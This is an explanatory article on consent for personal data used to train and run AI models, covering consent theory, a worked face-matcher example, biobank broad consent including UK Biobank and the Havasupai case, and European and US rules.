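# Consent for data used to train AI models and for data processed when they are used

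## What consent does and how training differs from deployment

Consent for AI data is the permission that people give, or refuse, for organisations to use information about them in artificial-intelligence systems. Most of these systems run on a model, which is a very large set of numbers. People's data are used at two stages. During training, engineers run a program over many examples, often photographs, medical records or private messages, to adjust the numbers until the model can perform a task such as matching faces, predicting illness or answering questions. During deployment, an organisation such as a hospital, employer or shop runs the finished model on a particular person's data. The people whose data trained the model may be entirely different from the people it is later used on, and this causes many of the difficulties with consent.

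Consent rules are older than AI and come largely from medicine. *Decorum*, an ancient Greek text in the Hippocratic collection, advised physicians to conceal most things from their patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine of informed consent replaced that attitude only in the twentieth century. After the Nazi medical experiments, the Nuremberg Code made the voluntary consent of a research subject "absolutely essential". Privacy law took up a related idea in the 1970s. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) traces most modern privacy statutes to the Fair Information Practices, principles from a proposed US federal code that aimed to give people control over how information about them is collected and used. Both traditions assumed that the doctor or record-keeper could identify the person and ask for consent.

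### What makes a consent valid

A surgeon who cuts into a patient commits an assault unless the patient has consented. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, likened this power to magic, since a person can change what somebody else may do just by agreeing to it. Consent lifts a duty that one person owes another, and no other duty. If Ana lets a friend read her diary, the friend no longer wrongs Ana by reading it, but may still wrong Ana's sister, whose secrets fill half the pages. The duty also doesn't depend on harm. A lodger who reads the diary in secret, tells nobody and puts it back has still wronged Ana. Likewise, a developer who used someone's photographs without asking cannot prove they did nothing wrong by showing that no one got hurt.

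Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, treat consent as a waiver. According to *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, they hold that consent sets aside an ethical requirement in a limited way and a particular context, which permits an act that would otherwise be unacceptable. The requirement still applies to everyone else and on every other occasion.

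Writers list the conditions of a valid consent differently. Four recur: the person understands what she is agreeing to, agrees freely, agrees to something in particular, and can change her mind. (Medical writers add that she must have the mental capacity to decide.)

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that the five elements the literature usually names (disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself) do not define informed consent. A doctor who undergoes a procedure she already understands can give informed consent without being told anything. On their definition, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a procedure, with substantial understanding and largely free of control by others. They distinguish this from "effective" consent, which is any consent that satisfies an institution's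 rules. In their example, a nineteen-year-old decides after long thought to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where patients can consent to surgery only from twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but the hospital does not have effective consent. Online, the opposite usually happens. When someone clicks "I agree" beneath terms she has not opened, the company's paperwork is in order even though she has authorised very little.

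Philosophers mostly agree that coercion invalidates consent, and define coercion roughly as a threat to leave someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. They disagree about people who simply lack alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some hold that he cannot consent freely because none of his options is decent. But the same reasoning would forbid doctors to give a rich patient an unpleasant drug if nothing else could save her. One reply is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a robber's does. By that test, a building that adds a camera lane at its entrance takes an option away from visitors only if it also closes its reception desk.

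Consent is also always to some description of what will happen. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that agreeing to a description does not mean agreeing to its logical implications, its consequences or its finer details. A patient can agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive the bad news it may bring. O'Neill concludes that people consent, in the required sense, to rather little. Manson and O'Neill later added that no consent can be fully specific, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. Medical research has tried compromises such as broad consent, in which people give one permission for future uses that researchers can describe only by general type, and dynamic consent, in which they hear of new uses and can revise their choices.

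Finally, a person can withdraw consent. Participants may leave a medical trial at any point, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data. Existing models of consent for research and health data hardly mention withdrawal, according to *Consent as a compositional act*, a paper on keeping and reusing such data.

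### How a million photographs become a face matcher

Suppose a company wants to sell a face matcher, software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. It gathers twenty photographs of each of a million people from a photo-sharing site, including Marta, who has posted there for years. The company sells the matcher to the owner of an office block, and Daniel, who has never used the site, arrives there for a meeting.

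The matcher starts out as a network of tens of millions of numbers, its parameters, with random values. The training program feeds in a photograph, and arithmetic with the parameters turns it into a list of 512 numbers, which one can picture as a point on the surface of a sphere (in 512 dimensions instead of three). Engineers call the point an embedding. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, who trained 180 such matchers from scratch, describe the usual recipe. A temporary component holds one slot for each person in the collection. If the point for one of Marta's photographs lies too far from Marta's slot, or too near someone else's, the program registers an error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this for a small batch of photographs at a time:

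new parameters = old parameters − step size × average slope of the error over the batch

Öztürk and Marcel's full collection held about 4 million photographs of 205,990 people. They worked in batches of 128, so one pass took about 31,000 adjustments, and the forty passes of the longest runs took about 1.25 million. Gradually the points for each person's photographs form a cluster, and the clusters of different people move apart. The engineers then discard the component with the slots, the only part of the system that had a place for each person, and ship the parameters, which contain no photographs.

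A camera at the door photographs Daniel. The software uses the same arithmetic to turn his face into a point f, then compares f with a point e that it computed earlier from a picture his host supplied. Both points lie at distance 1 from the centre of the sphere, so the sum e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + … + e₅₁₂f₅₁₂ measures how close their directions are. It equals 1 when the directions are the same and falls as they diverge. The door opens if the sum exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen.

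The training data included nothing about Daniel. The matcher works on him because its parameters capture general patterns in faces, such as which features change when a head turns or the light is poor, and which stay the same. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies*, a chapter of a data protection course on a European Union site, describes the rules at the core of any such model as generalised statistical patterns from the training data. The building's owner paid for this learned ability to match people who were not in the training data.

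Each of those regularities appears in the photographs of thousands of people. Marta's twenty pictures are one millionth of the company's collection. If the company had left them out and changed nothing else, the parameters would have been slightly different and the matcher about as good. In Öztürk and Marcel's runs, accuracy generally rose with the number of people, but the gains shrank beyond 100,000. The effect could be larger if very many people, or most of one group, refused.

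### What remains of one person

The parameters may still hold some trace of Marta. Öztürk and Marcel asked how well an outsider who sees only embeddings could tell members of the training set from strangers. Training pulls the embeddings of each member's photographs together, so members' clusters may be tighter than strangers'. The simplest of the four measures averages the similarity of every pair among several photographs of one person, and a high average suggests membership. Öztürk and Marcel then calculated the chance that a random member scores higher than a random stranger, where 0.5 means guessing. They varied the size of the network, the training formula, the length of training and the number of people. The number of people mattered most, and the trace weakened steadily as it grew. This finding comes from comparing members with strangers from the same collection, which is the fair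 comparison because strangers from other collections, with odder poses or wider age gaps, made the trace look stronger than it was.

On this evidence, Marta is better hidden among a million people than among a thousand. But this is an average, and memorisation tends to expose people who already stand out. Öztürk and Marcel cite a theoretical result of Feldman's that when a collection has a long tail of unusual cases, a model must memorise some of them to come near the lowest possible error. If Marta's face resembles thousands of others in the collection, the network can learn where to place hers from their photographs. If hardly anyone looks like her, it can learn this only from her own photographs, so its parameters have to carry something particular to her.

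A model can reveal more than whether a person's data was in its training set. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019) reports an early experiment in which Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed a meaningful image of a person in a face recogniser's training set, using the confidence scores that the system returned with its answers. A door matcher need not return such scores. Models that produce text can expose training data more directly, and *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) warns that a model may output personal data from its training set.

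### The woman in the photographs and the man at the door

The company copies twenty photographs from Marta. It has no use for her name and needs to know only that all twenty show the same person. The building measures Daniel's face and uses the measurement to infer whether he is the visitor expected at ten or someone not on the list. This is inferred information, which he did not supply himself, and it can be far more intimate than a name. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) retells the story of the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. A father complained that his teenage daughter was getting advertisements for baby goods, and later found out that she was pregnant. She had given Target only her shopping history, but the company could infer her pregnancy from it because it knew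 what other pregnant women bought.

Marta's risks are that a thief could copy the photograph collection or that somebody could extract a trace of her from the model. If the door makes a mistake, Daniel may be locked out or stopped as someone the owner has barred. The system also logs his arrival. The people who supply the data may also be poorer than those who benefit from it. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a medical system whose developers train it on records from public hospitals in poorer areas and then sell it to private clinics.

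Before training, the company could have told Marta that it would train a face matcher on her photographs, but not who would buy the matcher, because it did not yet know. On O'Neill's account, Marta's agreement would cover the training but not the matcher's use at an office door, let alone in a police search. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the scope problem. In their example, an actor records her voice to train a model for audiobooks, and the same model could later imitate her making political endorsements. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible. That seems too strong for a face matcher, since a company could at least list its likely uses by type, but more persuasive for systems that generate speech or text on request.

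A sign at the door can tell Daniel nearly everything he needs to know, including what the camera measures, how long the record lasts and who can see it. It is less certain that he agrees freely if he has come for a job interview and the reception desk has closed. Marta could have refused without losing anything if someone had asked her, but developers often don't ask. Clearview AI, whose face recognition tool police forces came to use widely, gathered billions of images from social media and other sites without telling the people in them. Even a scrupulous developer would have to identify and contact a million people. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies* lists this burden among the main difficulties of relying on consent for training.

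Daniel can undo most of it afterwards. The building can delete his photograph, embedding and log entry, and the matcher will run as before because it never depended on them. But he cannot undo a refusal of entry that has already made him miss the interview. Marta can ask the company to delete her photographs and leave her out of future models, but the existing parameters stay as they are. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that her trace remains in them unless the company retrains the model from scratch, and they expect some residue even then. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* calls withdrawal after training pointless as a way to stop unwanted results. That is about right for the matcher already on sale, but deletion still reduces what a thief could steal and keeps her out of the next version.

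### Three objects of permission

People in this story might give or refuse permission for three separate things. The first is the use of their records, such as the company training on Marta's photographs. The second is the use of a model on them, such as the building running the matcher on Daniel. The third is the existence of software that can match the face of anyone who walks past a camera.

Permission for one use settles little about the others. If Marta refuses the use of her record, the company will train on the records of the other 999,999 people, and the camera will match her as readily as Daniel when she visits. If Daniel refuses to let the building use the matcher on him, another building can still buy it. A traveller may welcome an airport's face gate but object to her holiday pictures being in a training collection, or the reverse.

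Individual permission probably cannot determine whether the capability exists. If one refusal could stop it, any one of a million people could veto it for all the rest. Otherwise, the question put to Marta is only about her record. Societies do not usually ask each person about measures that affect everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that hardly anyone thinks a change to traffic rules needs every citizen's consent, though it may alter accident rates on a large scale.

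O'Neill met a version of the problem in genetics, where a young person's positive test for Huntington's disease also shows that a parent without symptoms will develop it. She suggests two stages: public consent to the system that collects and uses the data, then limited individual consent to particular acts within it. Political thinkers have long used public consent to justify the coercive power of governments, as Manson and O'Neill note in *Consent: Nuremberg, Helsinki and beyond*. Public consent is hard to do well. Iceland's DeCode project, which linked health, genetic and family records, used two such stages, and critics objected to how it handled the public one. King and Meinhardt reach a similar view from privacy law, arguing that individual data rights cannot address harms that build up across a society.

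Existing laws mostly address the use of a person's record and the use of a model on that person. The GDPR covers personal data both in training and when someone runs the finished system on a person. An organisation needs a legal ground for each, and consent is only one of the possible grounds. Neither Marta nor Daniel gets a say in whether the matcher should exist. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to that question, since developers must meet its conditions before they put high-risk systems on the market. But meeting those conditions does not require permission from anyone in the photographs or in front of the camera.

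## Broad consent in biobanks

A biobank is a store of blood, tissue and other samples, usually linked to the medical records of the people who gave them. Researchers use it for decades, often for studies that nobody had thought of when the samples were collected. Like the company that copied Marta's photographs, its organisers can tell people what they are collecting but not everything it will be used for. Many biobanks deal with this by asking for broad consent.

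### Why biobanks stopped asking about each study

Early consent rules for medical research suited a doctor testing one drug on a few dozen patients. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) describes consent in that period as a single decision, made at one time, about one study. This kind of consent became a burden once researchers began to use the same samples repeatedly.

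UK Biobank, a charity, enrolled half a million people in Britain, mostly in their forties, fifties and sixties. Each spent two or three hours at an assessment centre, where staff took measurements such as grip strength and lung function and collected blood, saliva and urine for storage. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026). If they had carried out only a thousand projects and each had needed fresh permission, UK Biobank would have sent out 500 million requests. Some volunteers would have moved house or died, and others would have stopped answering. *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI* (Nogel, 2026) warns that asking again for every analysis would leave out people whom researchers cannot reach, which could bias the results. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025), a critique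 of UK Biobank, also suggests that it probably chose broad consent because of the cost of contacting everybody.

UK Biobank explained in its *further information leaflet* that it was "impossible to predict all of the uses" of volunteers' samples over the coming decades. In its main *Information Leaflet* (2010), it warned volunteers that they could not allow some types of research and refuse others. Barn notes that some members of the public had asked for that choice during the early consultations. At the assessment centre, each volunteer pressed "I agree" beside seven statements on a touch screen, according to UK Biobank's consent manual (2011). One gave permission to use their medical records and other information for "health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)".

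Ethicists have proposed several arrangements between asking every time and never asking:

| Form of consent | What the person agrees to | What happens when a new project comes along |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described study | Researchers ask again |
| Tiered | The types of research she ticks on a list | Researchers may use her sample if she ticked that type |
| Dynamic | A first set of uses, with a channel such as an app for later ones | She hears about the project and can change her choices |
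| Broad | Research of a general type, under stated safeguards | A committee or the biobank checks that the project fits |
| Blanket | Any use at all | Nobody needs to check |

People often confuse broad consent with blanket consent. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen et al., 2025) distinguishes the two by the limits on broad consent. A broad consent form can rule out commercial or genetic studies, for example, and usually comes with ethics review and a right to withdraw.

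### Who checks the details

Under broad consent, someone else has to review the details that the donor never saw. Rothstein and colleagues explain that an ethics committee usually reads each new application and decides whether it falls within what donors agreed to. At UK Biobank, by contrast, an ethics committee approves the biobank as a whole, and the biobank then decides which researchers get access, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026). Barn points out that people involved with UK Biobank have called its data access policy "relatively permissive" in print. An independent Ethics and Governance Council used to oversee the project, but UK Biobank has replaced it with an advisory committee of its own board.

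UK Biobank also publishes a list of approved projects. Volunteers can read it and object, but only after a project has been approved, and they have to remember to check the list.

Her remaining safeguard is withdrawal, for which the leaflet set out three levels. Under "no further contact", UK Biobank stops writing to her but goes on collecting her health records. Under "no further access", it also stops collecting records, though researchers keep what they have. Only "no further use" closes her data to new research and commits UK Biobank to destroying her samples, apart from any remnants it cannot trace. Even then, her data stay in analyses already done. Barn adds that many volunteers are reaching the age at which people lose mental capacity, and argues that they can then no longer withdraw. The 2010 leaflet did let somebody else complete the form for a volunteer who was too ill, so withdrawal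 may still be possible for some of them.

### The Havasupai blood samples

Ethics reviewers can approve a project that donors would not recognise as the one they joined. A well-known example involves the Havasupai, a tribe who live within the Grand Canyon and among whom more than half of the adults had type 2 diabetes. In 1989, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why the disease was spreading and whether he could help. Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist at the university, because researchers had linked diabetes to genes in another tribe.

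The tribal council authorised a study of genes and diabetes in May 1990, and the researchers collected blood from that June until 1994. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports about 400 donors, all of whom signed a form allowing researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* quotes the same wording but reports about 100 donors in 1990 and 130 later, and says the researchers never sought written informed consent. Both say the donors believed they were giving blood for diabetes research.

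The researchers did not find the genetic link, and they dropped the diabetes study in 1991 without telling the tribe. They and others kept using the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding, alcoholism and the tribe's migrations and origins. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned at a dissertation presentation what researchers had done with her sample.

The tribe sued the Arizona Board of Regents and the researchers in 2004. According to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, the university's research ethics committee had approved work on schizophrenia as well as diabetes. Members of the tribe said nobody had made this clear to them and that they would have refused because mental illness carried a heavy stigma. The parties settled in April 2010. The tribe received money and got its samples back, and no trial decided whether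 "behavioral/medical disorders" covered the later studies.

If the donors did sign, the university may have had what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, which satisfies an institution's rules, for research that the donors had never knowingly authorised. But in the Havasupai case the tribal council had also given permission, which covered only diabetes. The researchers relied on the wider wording in the form.

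The council's permission mattered because much of this research was about the tribe, including members who never gave blood and so had no chance to refuse. A paper on schizophrenia or inbreeding among the Havasupai describes them as much as it describes the donors, and employers or neighbours who hear of it may treat them accordingly. A study of the tribe's origins may contradict what their families taught them about where they come from. Removing names from the samples would not have prevented these harms. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US regulators treat samples without personal identifiers as outside the rules on human subjects, but that a group can still suffer stigma if the samples keep the group's name. Individual tiered consent would have let donors refuse research on mental illness, but it would have protected the other members only if enough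 donors refused.

### The case for and against

The oldest objection to broad consent is that it isn't informed. A donor who doesn't know the aim of a study can hardly judge its risks, and van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues quote one critic's fear that broad consent would become "a sieve, not a safeguard". Defenders answer that specific consent is impossible because biobanks exist to serve research that nobody has planned yet. They add that a person may sensibly leave the details to others, as when appointing a trustee, and that denying people this option would be paternalistic.

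This is a good answer as long as the donor gets a fair picture of what she is leaving to others. Barn argues that UK Biobank's volunteers did not get one. The project's leaflet described commercial users as companies "looking for new treatments", and a reader could easily assume that treatment was the only commercial purpose. Volunteers could have telephoned to ask about other uses, but few would have thought to ask about insurers or embryo screening. Barn proposes a modest remedy, which is to include the controversial uses among the examples.

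A participant's circumstances may also change after she consents. Rothstein and colleagues imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives a biobank a blood sample and unlimited access to her future health records. Years later, those records may cover a mental illness, an addiction or domestic violence. She can withdraw, but she has probably forgotten that she signed. Rothstein and colleagues propose that US law limit access to future records to a period such as five years, after which researchers would have to ask again. Researchers are likely to object that they would lose participants. Rothstein and colleagues reply that only new records would be lost, since existing records and samples would stay available, and that convenience cannot override a participant's right to leave.

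Dynamic consent would go further and tell donors about each new use. But with a thousand projects, donors could get a notice every week, and they would soon stop reading them, as people do with website terms. Biobanks can also lose touch with their donors. In June 2026 an oversight committee at UK Biobank (2026) recommended that the charity obtain contact details for all its participants, after it had taken too long to reach them about a data leak.

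van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues propose a compromise that they call dynamic broad consent. Donors would give one broad permission and then receive regular news, perhaps through an app, of finished and planned studies. They could withdraw from a single study or from everything, and those who did nothing would stay in. This seems the best of the proposals for a very large biobank, because it asks for a donor's attention only when she has an objection. Whether it works depends on how clearly the biobank describes its plans. A notice about "statistical methods for complex traits" would have alerted few people to embryo screening.

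All of these arrangements except specific consent require donors to trust the people who run the biobank. The philosopher Heather Widdows warned early on that trust improves on broad consent alone only to the extent that the oversight is sound. Barn relies heavily on this point in criticising UK Biobank's move to in-house committees.

### What donors say they want

Surveys generally find support for broad consent, but the level of support depends on the question. Garrison and colleagues reviewed the American research in 2016. In Nogel's summary, support was often higher when broad consent was the only option offered, and it fell when participants could choose among finer options or when the question mentioned commercial access. One would expect this from people who prefer finer options but would accept broad consent rather than be left out. If broad consent is the only option, their agreement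 shows that they want to take part but reveals little about which form of consent they prefer.

Richter and colleagues found something similar among a large group of German patients in 2018. According to Nogel, patients who understood broad consent better were more willing to take part, but also more strongly opposed to a rule that researchers must never report findings back to them. Many supported the research despite disagreeing with the rule, so their signatures don't mean they approved of every clause.

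van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues interviewed 22 people from German patient organisations by telephone between October 2022 and March 2023. Thirteen were members of two organisations that run their own patient registries, and nine were leaders of various groups, many of them concerned with rare diseases. Twelve of the 22 made favourable remarks about broad consent, often because they wanted to give something back or because research on a rare disease needs as many records as possible. But when discussing the details, a majority did not want to agree without knowing the purpose of the research, which broad consent leaves open. Several wanted consent to expire, and one proposed renewing it every five years. The leader of one group added that patients with rare diseases are easy to recognise even in data without names. The sample is small and the participants know the subject unusually well. But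 they also belong to groups that promote research, so the researchers expected any bias to favour broad consent.

Other donors care less about control. *The research relationship* (2025), a study based on UK Biobank, concludes that participants hold the biobank responsible for decisions about research and do not seek control through their consent. They see signing as the "opening act" of a relationship that the biobank should maintain by communicating with them.

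UK Biobank reports that very few people have withdrawn. This alone is weak evidence that participants are content, since people forget what they signed. The evidence became somewhat stronger in 2026, when the charity wrote to every participant about the leak so that they could decide whether to stay, and requests to withdraw remained low. But the letter was about security, and nobody has written to all half a million participants to ask what they think of insurers.

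### Models trained on UK Biobank

Neither the 2010 leaflet nor the consent form mentions artificial intelligence. UK Biobank has since set out its rules in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*. A researcher who trains a model on volunteers' records may keep it and license it to others. The researcher also owns the parameters but must send a copy to UK Biobank so that other researchers can use them. Before sharing the model, the researcher must determine whether anyone could use it to retrieve volunteers' records or generate equivalent ones, and may not share it if so. Researchers also may not feed the records into publicly available generative models, which produce text or images.

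These conditions sensibly address leakage, since a model can carry traces of the people in its training data, but they do little to govern how a buyer uses a model that leaks nothing. The volunteers agreed to "health-related research", and a predictor trained in such research can later be used for purposes that have little to do with that research.

Insurance was the first of these uses to cause a public row. Insurers have trained risk-prediction algorithms on UK Biobank data in approved projects, and in 2023 *The Observer*, a British newspaper, reported that they had access. According to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers' knowledge* (2023), the biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, called the article extremely misleading, because volunteers had agreed to approved health research by commercial organisations as well as universities. The leaflet had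 promised that insurance companies would not receive "any individual's information". Barn takes this to mean that insurers would get no identifiable records, but thinks the public understood it to mean that they would get nothing. UK Biobank argues that measuring the risk of disease more accurately is health research in the public interest. This is true of the research, but Barn worries that insurers could later use the same knowledge to raise premiums or turn people away, and the consent form did nothing to prevent that.

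UK Biobank data has also contributed to embryo screening, though less directly. In 2015 a researcher gained access to study the genetics of traits such as height, body mass and cognitive ability. He and his colleagues trained a predictor on data from nearly all of the biobank's volunteers, and he later co-founded Genomic Prediction, an American company that scores embryos for couples undergoing IVF. The company now screens only for disease risk and regards height and intelligence as too controversial. Another company, Heliospect Genomics, gained access in 2023 and has claimed that its methods could add more than six IQ points to a child, though the science behind this is contested. Any such capability came partly from the data of volunteers who thought they were helping to cure disease.

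Barn concludes that such uses arguably break the terms of consent. This is debatable for the original research, since the form also referred to promoting health throughout society, and a reviewer in 2015 would have seen an ordinary genetics project. The later commercial use is much harder to reconcile with what volunteers read. Barn concedes that closer ethical review when the project was approved might not have caught it. Withdrawal now comes too late to affect the companies' existing predictors, as it did for the matcher trained on Marta's photographs.

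In April 2026, Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, said that sellers had advertised UK Biobank data on a Chinese online marketplace, and that at least one of three listings appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The data contained no names or addresses, and nobody is thought to have bought them. UK Biobank's investigation traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, somebody outside the approved team had used a registered researcher's login. Users could take records out because the platform did not check outgoing files. UK Biobank has closed the platform until it has such a check.

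Murray reassured the House that the volunteers had given explicit consent, knowing that researchers around the world would use their data. But they had agreed to use by approved researchers, not by sellers on a marketplace. The episode had little to do with the breadth of the consent, since a volunteer who had approved every project individually would have been just as exposed.

A separate dispute concerns records from family doctors. Rothstein and colleagues report that only a minority of doctors had released their patients' records to UK Biobank. The biobank can now obtain the records without asking the doctors. medConfidential, a group that campaigns on medical privacy, objects in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) that the records come from a dataset the health service had assembled for "pandemic only" use. UK Biobank's volunteers had agreed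 to the use of their medical records, but the group's complaint is about the promise attached to the dataset, which matters to patients who never joined the biobank.

### From a sample to an inference

Insurers and embryo screeners use volunteers' data to make predictions about other people. Researchers can also use models to infer new information about donors from their old samples. Nogel calls the difference between what a donor provided and what researchers can later infer from it the "sample–data–inference gap".

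Suppose that Ilona gives a blood sample to a Hungarian biobank in 2026. A laboratory sequences her genome from the sample, and the resulting data include a rare variant whose meaning nobody knows. In 2032 a research group analyses the stored genomes using a retrained model and a larger reference collection, and the model classifies her variant as a likely cause of hereditary cancer. Ilona did not supply this conclusion, which did not exist in 2026. Her daughter may also carry the variant.

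Under Hungary's Act XXII of 2025, Ilona can give broad consent to present and future medical research of "national strategic significance", a wide category that includes work on early detection, major causes of death and better treatment. Her consent is voluntary and she can withdraw it. The biobank replaces her name with a code, and each later project needs authorisation and ethics review. Before she signs, the biobank must tell her that she will receive no information about results. A decree also forbids anyone to use the code to find her for her own benefit or that of a close relative. If other laboratories confirmed in 2033 that the variant is dangerous and that surgery would help, there would be no way to warn her under the research rules.

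One reason for such a rule is that most raw outputs of a model are uncertain, and they are less reliable for populations that are scarce in the training data. Another is that a false alarm about cancer can frighten a family and lead to needless operations. UK Biobank also promised not to return results, although it makes an exception when a radiographer notices a possibly serious abnormality on a scan. Nogel accepts these reasons for caution but thinks they do not justify never returning results. She argues that a signature can record a choice not to know if somebody explained what that choice might mean, but it cannot show that the person accepted consequences nobody could have foreseen.

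Nogel instead proposes "bounded and reciprocal" broad consent. The form would name the research fields, the commercial partners and the foreseeable uses of AI, including model training. If a model's main purpose changed, or it moved from research into clinics, there would be a new review and sometimes a new choice for the donor. The biobank would register each project publicly before it began. An independent team would examine serious findings. If a finding was confirmed and treatable, and the donor had asked to know, her doctor or another intermediary would contact her. Researchers would not have to search for such findings.

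An introductory passage of the GDPR recognises that scientists cannot always specify their purposes when they collect data. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted draft Guidelines 1/2026 on scientific research for public consultation. The draft allows broad consent if the research field is clearly defined and people are kept informed and have an effective right to withdraw. It also separates agreeing to take part in a study from consent as the legal ground for processing data. UK Biobank already makes this distinction under British law, where its legal grounds for processing data are legitimate interests and the public interest.

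Nogel argues that the flexibility of broad consent covers only purposes that are unknown when people consent, and that a biobank should not leave foreseeable ones vague. UK Biobank could fairly say in 2010 that it had not foreseen today's models. Biobanks recruiting now can foresee them, so they should tell the people they invite, in writing, that researchers will train AI on their records and may sell the result.

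### Permits in place of signatures

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 European Union regulation, relies much less on the donor's signed consent. Its rules on secondary use, the use of health records for purposes such as research, apply from 26 March 2029. They expressly allow training, testing and evaluating algorithms and AI systems, and they cover inferred information as well as what patients and doctors recorded.

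A developer who wants records will apply to a health data access body, a public office in a member state, and give the purpose. If the office agrees, it issues a permit that lasts only as long as the purpose requires, up to ten years, and the developer can ask to extend it by another ten. The developer works on the records inside a secure computing environment. The records are anonymous by default, but if the developer shows that anonymous records are not enough, the office can supply coded ones while someone else keeps the key.

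Patients do not sign a consent form for secondary use of their data, but they can opt out within limits that the regulation sets. Including patients by default spares researchers from collecting half a million signatures and gives them records from people who would never have volunteered. But it also brings in patients who have not heard of the scheme. Broad consent would at least have given them a form, even if it told them little about AI.

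The regulation is more generous than the Hungarian law about findings on individuals. If a developer reports a significant finding about a patient whose data are coded, the access body passes it to the hospital or other holder of the records, which can identify her. The holder then informs her or her doctor as national law provides, unless she has asked not to know.

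## The Common Rule and its 2017 revision

Patients in Europe will be able to opt out when developers train AI on their health records. American researchers can often use the same kind of records without offering patients a choice, mainly because the Common Rule, the US rules on research ethics, protects only "human subjects". Patients usually no longer meet that definition once their names are removed from the records.

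### What the rule covers

The Common Rule dates from 1991, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted a shared text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The rule covers research on people that these agencies conduct, support or, in some cases, regulate. It usually doesn't cover a company that trains a model with its own money.

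Researchers covered by the rule generally need informed consent from the people they study and approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that can reject a study or require changes. An IRB has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution.

*Protection of Human Subjects*, in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), contains the current wording. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which roughly means findings that hold beyond the people studied. A living person becomes a human subject if a researcher deals with her directly, for example by interviewing her or drawing blood, and studies the results. She also becomes one if the researcher uses private information about her, such as a medical record, and can readily work out who she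 is. Lawyers call such information identifiable. The same applies to blood or tissue samples, known as biospecimens, if the researcher can readily tell whose they are.

### The 2015 proposal

Under the 1991 rule, a laboratory could take blood left over from a routine test, remove the name and use it for research without asking the patient. In September 2015, the departments proposed revising the rule to count every biospecimen as coming from a human subject, with or without a name (HHS, *NPRM 2015*). Researchers would have needed the donor's written consent, though broad consent would have been enough, and IRBs would have had less freedom to waive it. One argument for the change was that the DNA in blood can identify the donor even without a label.

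The departments received more than 2,100 comments. COGR, an association of research universities, analysed them with other university groups and found that 94 percent of 204 responses from universities and medical centres opposed the changes on biospecimens. It also found that 568 of a separate group of 906 responses addressed the wider definition of a human subject. Of these, 61 percent opposed it and 36 percent supported it. The associations had an interest in the outcome, and people who write to a regulator are not a random sample of patients, but the institutions that would have had to collect the consents clearly opposed the biospecimen changes.

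Some of the commenters' objections were practical. They expected fewer samples, from a narrower range of people, and warned that the change could make donors easier to identify. A laboratory that wants to honour a donor's choice has to know which sample is hers, so it must keep the link between donor and sample that anonymity would remove.

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, objected too. G2 Intelligence's *National Academies' Report Offers Hope for Scrapping Proposed Changes to Research Regulations* quotes their view that research on leftover samples had improved health for nearly 150 years "with little evidence of harm to individuals". This is a serious point, but people who never learn that a laboratory used their blood are unlikely to report harm, and harm to individuals would not include what happened to the Havasupai as a tribe.

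Even if the proposal had succeeded, most AI training on health data would have gone on as before. The wider definition covered samples, not records, so it would have applied to training a model on genomes from stored blood but not on doctors' notes.

### What the 2017 rule kept

The Federal Register published the final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in January 2017. The departments had dropped proposals to require consent for samples without names and to extend the rule to every clinical trial at institutions that receive federal research money, whoever paid for the trial. Researchers had to comply with most of the revised text from January 2019.

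The final rule kept broad consent as an option for storing and reusing identifiable records or samples, in section 46.116(d). Researchers must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover the studies that follow. Unless they plan to tell donors about each study, they must also warn donors that they "might have chosen not to consent to some" of the studies.

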